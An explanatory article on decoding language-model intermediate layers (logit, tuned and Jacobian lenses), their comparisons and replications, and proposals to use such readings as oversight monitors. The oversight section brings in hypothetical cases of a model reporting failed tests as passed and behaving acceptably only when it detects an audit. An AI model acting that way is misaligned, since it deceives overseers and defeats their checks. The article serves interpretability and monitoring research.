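# Provisional predictions inside language models and their use for oversight

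## What is a provisional prediction?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Given some text, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The computation passes through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, and the model takes its output from the state after the last layer. Researchers can also decode the state after any earlier layer as though it were the last. The result is often a legible word, but it often differs from the word the model ends up producing. A provisional prediction is the output decoded from a layer before the last one.

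Researchers first collected these readings to find out how models work. Since 2023, some have also proposed using them to aid oversight, because a replaced guess might reveal something that the finished text leaves out. That depends on whether the guess was a rough first estimate, a step in a calculation, an answer that later layers suppressed, or a word that came from the decoding method and was never in the model.

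People often call provisional predictions "early", meaning that they come before the last layer. The word is slightly misleading because the very first layers tend to decode into nonsense or very common words, and much of the informative content is in the middle layers.

### From text to the next token

The best-known early work on provisional predictions used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but its successors share its basic design. Its largest version has 48 layers. If a sentence from the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 is cut off at "we train GPT-3, an aut", the correct continuation is "oregressive". GPT-3 is an autoregressive model, which means it feeds its own outputs back in as inputs.

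The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. In the example, the last token is "aut". An embedding matrix converts each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. At this stage, the vector for "aut" contains almost no information about the rest of the sentence.

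The vectors then go through the layers. A layer does not overwrite a vector. It computes an update and adds it, so that each token position has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, one from a component called attention and one from a component called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

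$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three smaller vectors from every position: a query, a key and a value. The more closely the query at "aut" matches the key at another position, the more of that position's value the head adds to the residual stream at "aut". A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Information that the passage is about a language model can reach the "aut" position only through attention.

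The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it much wider, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate attention mainly with routing and combining information, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving stored facts, though this division is only a tendency.

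After layer 48 the model rescales the vector, a step known as normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding, written $W_U$. This fixed matrix turns the final residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 it is simply the embedding matrix turned on its side. A function called softmax then converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

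$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next one, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

### Decoding a layer before the last

Nothing prevents an observer from applying the unembedding sooner. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this to GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. A lens, in this literature, is any method that decodes an intermediate residual-stream vector into vocabulary tokens. The logit lens uses the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, with no training:

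$$p_{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell})).$$

A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that a paper on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. But the name and most of the later work go back to the post.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the formula leaves out. Because layers only add, the final state of a model with $L$ layers is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the remaining layers contribute. Writing $u_k$ for the whole update from layer $k$,

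$$h_L = h_{\ell} + u_{\ell+1} + u_{\ell+2} + \dots + u_L.$$

The logit lens sets all the $u$ terms to zero, so it gives the output that the model would produce if every remaining layer added nothing. This output is well defined, but in normal use $W_U$ only receives vectors that have passed through every layer.

The result isn't guaranteed to make sense. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotations at the end, and compute the same outputs as GPT-2, while the logit lens returned gibberish at every intermediate layer. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in real models. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so it is easier to keep the same coordinates than to change them. The usual training procedure also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make a shared format likely but not certain.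 Later methods, including the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, insert an extra map between the layer and the unembedding to correct for changes of format.

For the text "we train GPT-3, an aut", the top-ranked guess from the logit lens was at first "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term for a receptor that responds to a nerve cell's own chemical signals. In later layers the top guess became "oregressive" and did not change again. Belrose and colleagues use the term "prediction trajectory" for the sequence of provisional predictions at one token position, from the first layer to the last.

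"Oreceptor" is a good way to finish the fragment "aut" but a poor way to finish the sentence, so the model may have completed the word from its spelling and then revised its guess once attention had brought in the context. The trajectory is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The top guess can also change when the underlying scores have changed only slightly. nostalgebraist warned that the top guess alone gives a narrow view of the distribution, because the eventual winner may already rank second or third while another token leads.

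### The proposal to use the readings for oversight

A monitor is a person or program that inspects a model's activity for signs of harmful or dishonest behaviour and can raise an alarm or block the output. Most monitors read text. Suppose a model has written some code and someone asks whether the tests passed. If the middle layers decode to "failed" but the reply is "passed", a monitor that also reads the middle layers has at least a reason to look closer, which it would not get from the reply alone. The idea behind this kind of oversight is that if a model forms one output and then replaces it, the first output might be informative.

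*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a forum post from July 2023, proposed an early version of this idea. The post came out of a training programme for alignment researchers and applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B, which Meta had released that month. It decoded the residual stream after each layer, and also the separate contributions of attention and the MLP within the layer. Most of the post is about what the different layers do. It ends with two suggestions for oversight, which it leaves to future work and does not test.

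One suggestion is to make oversight less expensive. A common safeguard uses a second model, the overseer, to read the main model's output and filter out anything unacceptable. If the overseer could detect partway through the computation that the output was going to be unacceptable, it could step in sooner, and the safeguard would be less expensive to run. The other suggestion is to look for signs of deception. A model might give an acceptable answer only because it detects that someone is auditing it. In that case, some intermediate state might decode to words about auditing, checking or human approval, even though the answer mentioned none of these.

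These suggestions depend on nearly opposite properties of the readings. Filtering sooner works only if the intermediate reading agrees with the eventual output, because the overseer uses it as a forecast. To detect deception, the overseer needs a reading that contains something the output lacks. Evidence that provisional predictions settle quickly on the final answer would therefore support filtering sooner but do little for detecting deception.

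In March 2023, before the forum post, Belrose and colleagues used trajectories to detect malicious inputs, meaning prompts written to hijack a model's instructions. The post was concerned instead with what the model itself might produce or conceal.

Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, propose making the readings a permanent part of the model. Decoders alongside selected layers would show their readings to an outside observer without feeding anything back into the computation. They hope this would give a warning before a harmful or incorrect conclusion reaches the final text. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Tong and Yu acknowledge that the main danger is a decoder producing fluent, plausible descriptions that are wrong. They consider such mistakes potentially worse than obvious noise because an auditor is more likely to believe them.

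### Four readings of a replaced guess

The oversight idea assumes that a replaced guess was an output the model could have given, but the guess could be at least three other things.

A provisional prediction may be a default guess, based on general word frequency or a standing bias rather than the prompt. When Llama-2-7B processes "The capital of Germany is", the first layer decodes to "nt". The forum post attributes this to how often "isn't" occurs in ordinary text, so the guess depends only on the word "is". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) explains such guesses by a shortage of information. The first layers have had little opportunity to gather context, and without context the best guess is a common token. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia. When a better guess replaces the default, it means only that the model has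 begun to take the prompt into account.

A replaced guess can also be an intermediate result, a concept the model computes on the way to the answer and replaces because it has already been used. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is "8", but the middle layers decode to "spider", which doesn't appear in the prompt. "Spider" is better described as a step the model needed to reach the number of legs than as an answer it considered and rejected.

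The case closest to the oversight idea is the rejected alternative, a candidate output that the model represented and could have produced, but that later processing made less likely because of its content. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a small but concrete example in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", components in the earlier layers predict "love", copying it from the sentence. An attention head in a later layer responds to that prediction, attends back to the first "love", and lowers the word's score, which favours "war". The head does this because the word is a repetition. An overseer would care far more about a candidate suppressed because it was false, harmful or likely to attract attention, and copy suppression is no evidence that models do that.

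Finally, the guess may be a decoding artefact, a token that appears because of the lens and not because the model represents it. nostalgebraist noticed that the first layers of GPT-2 sometimes decode to "weird nonsense", such as "Garland". That word has no obvious role in those sentences. It is more likely that the vector was not yet in a form the unembedding could read, and "Garland" came first because the lens always has to rank some token first.

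A monitor that raised an alarm at every replaced guess would constantly raise false alarms over default guesses and artefacts. Intermediate results could be useful even when the model hasn't rejected an answer. In the forum post's suggestion about deception, a decoded "audit" would be a concept that the model used on the way to its reply, much as it used "spider". So of the four readings, rejected answers and intermediate results could help an overseer in different ways, and default guesses and artefacts are noise for this purpose.

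It is often unclear which of them applies. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which a philosophy student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and read the layers with the logit lens. Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The model may have had a stereotyped answer ready and suppressed it, which an auditor would want to know. Or "steward" may only be a word that often appears near "pilot", or a step towards the idea of a second person on an aircraft. The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from the result.

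### Interventions and scores

Examining the readings more closely will not settle such cases. Barez and colleagues stress that the logit lens shows at most what an observer can recover from an activation, the vector at a given layer and position. It does not show what the model later uses. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

Ablation removes part of an activation, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Swapping exchanges one concept in an activation for another and leaves the rest alone. If the model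 relies on "spider" to count the legs, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. A change in the output is fairly direct evidence that the model uses what the experimenter altered. If the output stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, since the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

The usual measure of a monitor that turns readings into a numerical score is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on how rare positive cases are, so a monitor with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for hardly ever occurs.

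## How are intermediate layers decoded into words?

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. The two main alternatives each apply a different map before the unembedding. The tuned lens, from 2023, uses a map trained to match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses one that records how small changes at a layer affect what the model later writes. The three lenses can produce three different words from the same activation, so the choice of lens partly determines whether an observer finds a guess that the model later replaced.

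### Why the logit lens degrades in earlier layers

Each token has its own direction in the unembedding, and a vector scores highly for "Paris" only if it points along the "Paris" direction. Middle layers may store the same concept along another direction, which later layers convert to the "Paris" direction. Belrose and colleagues call this change representational drift. The logit lens leaves out more of this conversion when it decodes earlier layers.

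Belrose and colleagues measured how the storage format drifts across the layers of Pythia 12B, an open research model, by comparing the layers' covariance matrices. A covariance matrix records how much each number in the residual-stream vector varies from text to text, and which numbers vary together. Two layers that store information in the same format should have similar matrices. In Pythia, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. This trend was visible only after the researchers excluded two outlier dimensions, which appear at layer 4 and vary so much that they hide the pattern in the rest. Such outliers can also distort decoding on their own, because a number may be very large in one layer and ordinary in another.

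Besides drift, another problem is that the updates the logit lens leaves out may have an average far from zero. If later layers add roughly the same vector whatever the text, the unembedding will have come to depend on it, so leaving it out shifts every reading.

The logit lens is nearly useless on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer in place. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, the word the model had just processed. Treating those tokens as predictions would wrongly suggest that the model was about to repeat that word.

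The logit lens also favours some words regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, for both the lens and the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model in their comparison, with 160 million parameters, differed from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. A bias as large as the lens's makes it hard to interpret a trajectory across layers as the model revising its prediction. If a forecaster's estimates always moved in the same direction, the movement would reflect the forecaster's bias more than the evidence.

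### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both the drift and the missing constant. For each layer $\ell$ it has a matrix $A_{\ell}$, which changes the format of the vector, and a bias $b_{\ell}$, a fixed vector that stands in for the average of the missing updates:

$$p^{\mathrm{tuned}}_{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_{\ell}h_{\ell} + b_{\ell})\big).$$

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, called the bias. Training starts with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a bias of zero, so the formula is initially the same as the logit lens.

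Belrose and colleagues then adjust $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ to make the reading match the model's final distribution $p_L$ as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch by KL divergence:

$$\min_{A_{\ell},\,b_{\ell}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p^{\mathrm{tuned}}_{\ell})\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. The model stays frozen while the lens is trained. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction, including its mistakes, rather than the actual next word in the text. A lens trained on the actual next words could learn facts about language that the model never computed. Training takes little compute by the field's standards, with 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million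 tokens.

The tuned lens consistently predicted text more accurately than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and it was far less biased towards particular words. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, with a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of -0.78 between loss and similarity), which is good evidence that drift was a large part of what the map was correcting. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B, a base model, also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further.

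The weakness is that training rewards the lens for predicting the final output, regardless of how it does so. Suppose the prompt is about the number of legs an animal has, and a middle layer represents "spider". The model's final output will be "8", so a lens that outputs "spider" at that layer scores badly, while one that outputs "8" scores well even if the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

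### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A small change to the residual stream at position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position. Through attention, it also alters the final vectors at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which the $i$-th number of a final vector changes per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the intermediate vector, for very small changes. The J-lens averages the Jacobian over source positions $t$, over the same and later positions $t'$, and over many prompts:

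$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The reading then has the same form as before, with the averaged Jacobian as the map:

$$p^{J}_{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}h_{\ell})\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_{\ell}$ is the identity.

Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both a concept's general connection to words and its role in that prompt. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" might make "8" more likely. Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts mostly removes that effect, since hardly any of them involve counting legs. It preserves the general effect, which is that strengthening the "spider" representation makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The top-ranked tokens are therefore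 words that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, not necessarily the word it is about to say in this one.

To fit the lens, researchers run the model on a prompt and store every layer's activations. They then pick one number in the final vector and run a backward pass from it, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. This single pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer. They repeat it for each number in the vector, then average the results over positions and then over prompts. For a model the size of the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, ten prompts would take 16,000 backward passes.

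Gurnee and colleagues fitted the J-lens on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text resembling the model's training data. Even with ten prompts, it outperformed the other two lenses in their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the next-to-last layer instead of the last one because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Freezing the attention patterns during the backward pass, or taking a median instead of a mean, made fairly little difference. Once the lens is fitted, reading a layer takes one extra matrix multiplication.

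All three lenses output only single tokens. "Photosynthesis" takes more than one token, so the J-lens at best shows the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and rescaled the result by the covariance. The template lens can read "photosynthesis" directly. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

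### A worked example with three tokens

The differences are easier to see in a made-up model with two numbers in its residual stream and three tokens in its vocabulary. The unembedding rows are $(1,0)$ for "Paris", $(0,1)$ for "Rome" and $(-1,-1)$ for "the". An intermediate layer holds the vector $h = (1,2)$. The calculation omits normalisation.

The logit lens multiplies $h$ by each row. The scores are 1 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and $-3$ for "the". The lens therefore decodes $h$ as "Rome", with probabilities of about 73% for "Rome" and 27% for "Paris".

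Suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates, so that the averaged Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (2,1).$$

The scores are now 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and $-3$ for "the", so the J-lens outputs "Paris". The information was already present, but in a format that the logit lens decoded incorrectly.

A tuned lens with the identity matrix and a bias of $(-4,-4)$ gives $h + b = (-3,-2)$. The scores are $-3$ for "Paris", $-2$ for "Rome" and 5 for "the", so the lens decodes $h$ as "the" with a probability above 99%. It would also decode $(2,1)$ or $(0,0)$ as "the", so its output depends very little on $h$. Such a lens could score quite well in training if "the" were a common next word and the layer held little information that helped with prediction.

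The example also shows how to test a lens by intervention. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the intermediate layer. For the logit lens, the "Paris" direction is $(1,0)$. For the J-lens, it is a row of $W_U J$, which here is $(0,1)$. Removing the part of $h$ along the J-lens direction leaves $(1,0)$, which the later layers turn into $(0,1)$, and the model outputs "Rome". Removing the part along the logit-lens direction leaves $(0,2)$, which becomes $(2,0)$, and the model still outputs "Paris". Removing a lens's direction should change the output more if the model uses that direction.

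### Comparisons on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the same as the predicted output. The sets covered word association, facts that take two steps to recall, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. They applied each lens at one token position per prompt, at every layer, and checked whether the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 if the lens ranks the concept first in at least one layer for every prompt.

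The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and association and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for association and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that tracks the next token mostly shows punctuation. The test somewhat disadvantages the tuned lens because every prompt has an intermediate that differs from the output, but these are the relevant prompts for finding out what a model computes on the way to an answer.

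One of the two-step prompts has "Mars" as its intermediate step and "red" as its answer. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" as its top guess from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in its list. Someone who looked only at the tuned lens's top guesses over those layers would see the correct answer throughout, whereas the J-lens shows "red" replacing "Mars". Any count of how often predictions change from layer to layer therefore depends on the lens.

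The interventions gave the same ranking, which shows that the J-lens found more of what the model used, and not only more words that looked sensible to a reader. On the two-step prompts, ablating the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also produced the answer implied by the new concept substantially more often with J-lens directions, in all three sizes of Claude model that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

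The order reversed when the lenses were compared on agreement with the final output. The tuned lens was closest to the model's real next-token distribution at every depth, while the J-lens was furthest away, behind even the logit lens, through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the J-lens isn't meant to forecast the next token. An overseer who wants to stop a bad output sooner should probably use a different lens from one who wants to find something the output leaves out.

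The table shows what each lens tended to produce at different depths in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues.

| Depth (% of layers) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Noise | A guess set largely by its bias | Noise |
| About 38–58 | Mostly fragments | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts begin to appear |
| About 62–92 | Intermediate concepts | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
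| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

Even in the layers of the first row, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias from the tuned lens, its readings in those layers became almost identical to those of the logit lens. The matrix had almost no effect, and the whole advantage came from the bias, a vector that is the same for every input. This vector corresponds to the "the" in the toy example. It makes default guesses harder to study, because a common word that the tuned lens reads from an early layer may come from the lens rather than the model.

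Predicting the output better also doesn't always make a lens more useful for practical tasks. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. Steering works much better at some layers than at others. The paper compared all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and checked whether a lens could have identified the best one in advance. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, and the tuned lens did so for only one. For analogies, the tuned lens indicated layer 21 instead of layer 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8% of the best layer's effect. The paper attributes this to steering acting on the same directions that the logit lens measures, so correcting for later processing makes the estimate worse.

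### Why a regression and a Jacobian differ

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the rest of the network with a linear map, but only the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. He treats the tuned lens as a regression fitted to observed pairs of earlier and later states. When a middle layer represents basketball, the final layer usually contains related things that the model worked out in between. The regression includes these too, because they are correlated with basketball. The J-lens instead uses the Jacobian, which measures how the final layer would change if the basketball representation were very slightly stronger. Such a small change isn't enough to set off the further processing, so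 the J-lens's output stays close to what the activation already contained.

For example, suppose $x$ is 1 when a layer contains "spider" and 0 when it doesn't, and a later layer writes "8" only if $x$ is above one half. In the data, "8" appears every time "spider" does, so a regression line from $x$ to "8" has a slope of 1, and a lens built on regression decodes the layer as "8" as soon as "spider" is present. But changing $x$ from 1 to 1.01, or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't change whether the later layer writes "8". The true slope is therefore zero at both points, and so is the average Jacobian from "spider" to "8". The residual stream carries "spider" forward unchanged, so the Jacobian lens decodes the layer as "spider".

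Nanda also points to the average's inclusion of future positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", long before any question about his sport appears. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to come up later. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, versions of the J-lens restricted to the present token were only slightly better than the logit lens, and Nanda concludes that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from counting later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues did find the restricted version visibly better in the late-middle layers, an improvement their scores may not capture well.

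Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, arrive at a result that at first seems to contradict Nanda. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final vectors at the present and later positions, as a function of the intermediate vector $h$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, then under mild conditions on $f$

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

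The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression, so for Gaussian activations, averaging Jacobians gives the same matrix as running a regression.

The switch example shows how both can be right. There $x$ was always 0 or 1, which is far from a Gaussian bell curve. If $x$ had been Gaussian, some of its values would have fallen close to one half, where a nudge does flip the switch, and these would have raised the average Jacobian until it equalled the regression slope. This difference between the methods therefore depends on activations not being Gaussian, as when a concept is either clearly present or clearly absent. The theorem also concerns a least-squares fit to average future states, whereas the tuned lens minimises KL divergence on the next token and includes a bias. Those differences would make the two lenses differ even with Gaussian activations.

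Yan and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain why the J-lens is noisy in early layers. No linear map can reproduce the curvature of the remaining network, and the average Jacobian isn't even the best linear map when activations aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of the network contains nothing that the model could put into words yet, or contains such content in a form the lens can't read. The error analysis makes the second possibility more plausible, but large errors would appear in either case.

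### Replications and modifications

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, another open model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and had to write new test questions to suit the model. The multilingual and misspelling results held up, both when they read the intermediates and when they swapped them. The association scores looked poor, but Nanda counts that test as a success because their version accepted only one correct answer and related words ranked high. The poetry and arithmetic replications failed, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or a less capable model.

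The results for two-step facts were less clear, because swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was clearly more effective than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation for Claude. Nanda says he replicated the core claims and is convinced that the J-lens improves on the logit lens. But only two of the six tests clearly succeeded on Qwen, so the size of the improvement on other models is uncertain.

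A hobbyist's replication on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. But the main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and the J-lens also came last on that measure in Claude. The test didn't look for known intermediate concepts. The J-lens was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which is more troubling because that task should have suited it. GPT-2 is the model on which the logit lens was first shown to work, and very small models may have few unspoken intermediate concepts to find, so this is weak evidence about large models. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens is better everywhere.

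By contrast, *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reran the six prompt sets of Gurnee and colleagues, and the J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six. On misspelled words, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432. The choice of test seems to affect the results at least as much as the choice of model.

Replicating the lens takes fairly little compute. Nanda's team fitted one to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 chips.

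The standard recipe can also fail on models with unusual designs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied it to two models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Measuring effects on the state after the final loop gave unusable readings in both models. Changing only the target state in the fitting made the readings usable, and interventions along the new directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

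Several groups have tried to improve the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. They kept only the 20% of pairs with the strongest effects and treated the rest as noise. The correct intermediate then appeared among the top ten tokens in an average of 22.1 places per prompt, up from 18.7. Results on two-step facts didn't improve, and keeping only 1% of pairs made the average worse than using all of them. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

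A single average Jacobian is also used for every kind of context, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with separate weights.

Blank and colleagues address the early layers in a forum post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Their R-lens treats certain quantities, such as the variance used in normalisation, as constants during the backward pass so that errors build up less. They report a substantial advantage over the J-lens, which grows with model size. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the R-lens changes only the rules for constructing the map and leaves the model's own computation the same. If a different map can recover more from the same early activations, some of the noise in the J-lens's output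 comes from the lens itself.

### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

Other researchers, however, have found the lenses almost interchangeable. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the model had already settled on the correct answer, counting it as settled if that answer had a probability above 0.3. To make sure the result didn't depend on the lens, they repeated the check with a tuned lens on four combinations of model and benchmark. The results from the two lenses matched on at least 99.2% of steps in every combination.

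The toy example shows how this can happen. The top guess is "Rome" with the logit lens and "the" with the tuned lens. But if the question is whether "Paris" has a probability above 0.3, the answer is no with either lens, because the logit lens gives it 0.27 and the tuned lens gives it almost nothing. A yes-or-no question about one token doesn't measure how the lenses differ on the rest of the vocabulary.

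Two lenses can also agree often just because one verdict is much more common than the other. If each lens found the answer on 1% of steps, and never on the same steps, they would still agree 98% of the time. The figures from Li and colleagues are therefore good evidence that switching to a tuned lens wouldn't change their own conclusions, but not that the two lenses would show the same intermediate concepts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result from an exploratory check on 100 prompts, where replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens had no significant effect on the results for a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

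Li and colleagues found much less agreement between the logit lens and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate run of the model and has the model put its content into words. The two methods agreed on about 75% of 8,864 steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the correct answer. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the logit lens is conservative, missing answers that are present but rarely finding one that isn't. That interpretation is reasonable, but Patchscopes gives the model additional computation, so the model may have worked out the answer during the extra run instead of reading it from the activation.

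## How much do predictions change across layers in ordinary text?

Most of the words that a lens decodes from a model's first layer do not survive to the output. Gupta and colleagues measured this in four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points, gave each model the text before the cut, and used a tuned lens to find the top-ranked token after every layer. They then compared each layer's token with the model's final prediction. The flip rate is the share that differ:

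$$F_{\ell} = \Pr\big[\arg\max_v\, p_{\ell}(v) \neq \arg\max_v\, p_L(v)\big].$$

In the earliest layers the flip rate was roughly 60% to 80%, and it fell with depth.

### Common words and false alarms

The early guesses were mostly very common words. Gupta and colleagues divided each vocabulary into four groups by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The first group is the ten most common tokens. The next 90 make up 16–20% of the text, the next 900 another 16–21%, and the remaining tens of thousands 35–40%. In Pythia-6.9B, the top ten accounted for more than 75% of first-layer guesses but only about a third of final predictions. Tokens outside the top thousand made up about 10% of first-layer guesses, and their share roughly quadrupled by the last layer.

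Guesses of rare tokens were the most likely to change. Pythia's first-layer guess changed about 80% of the time when it was one of the ten most common tokens, and almost every time when it was outside the top hundred. These figures imply that Pythia replaced 80% to 85% of its first-layer guesses overall, slightly more than the general range.

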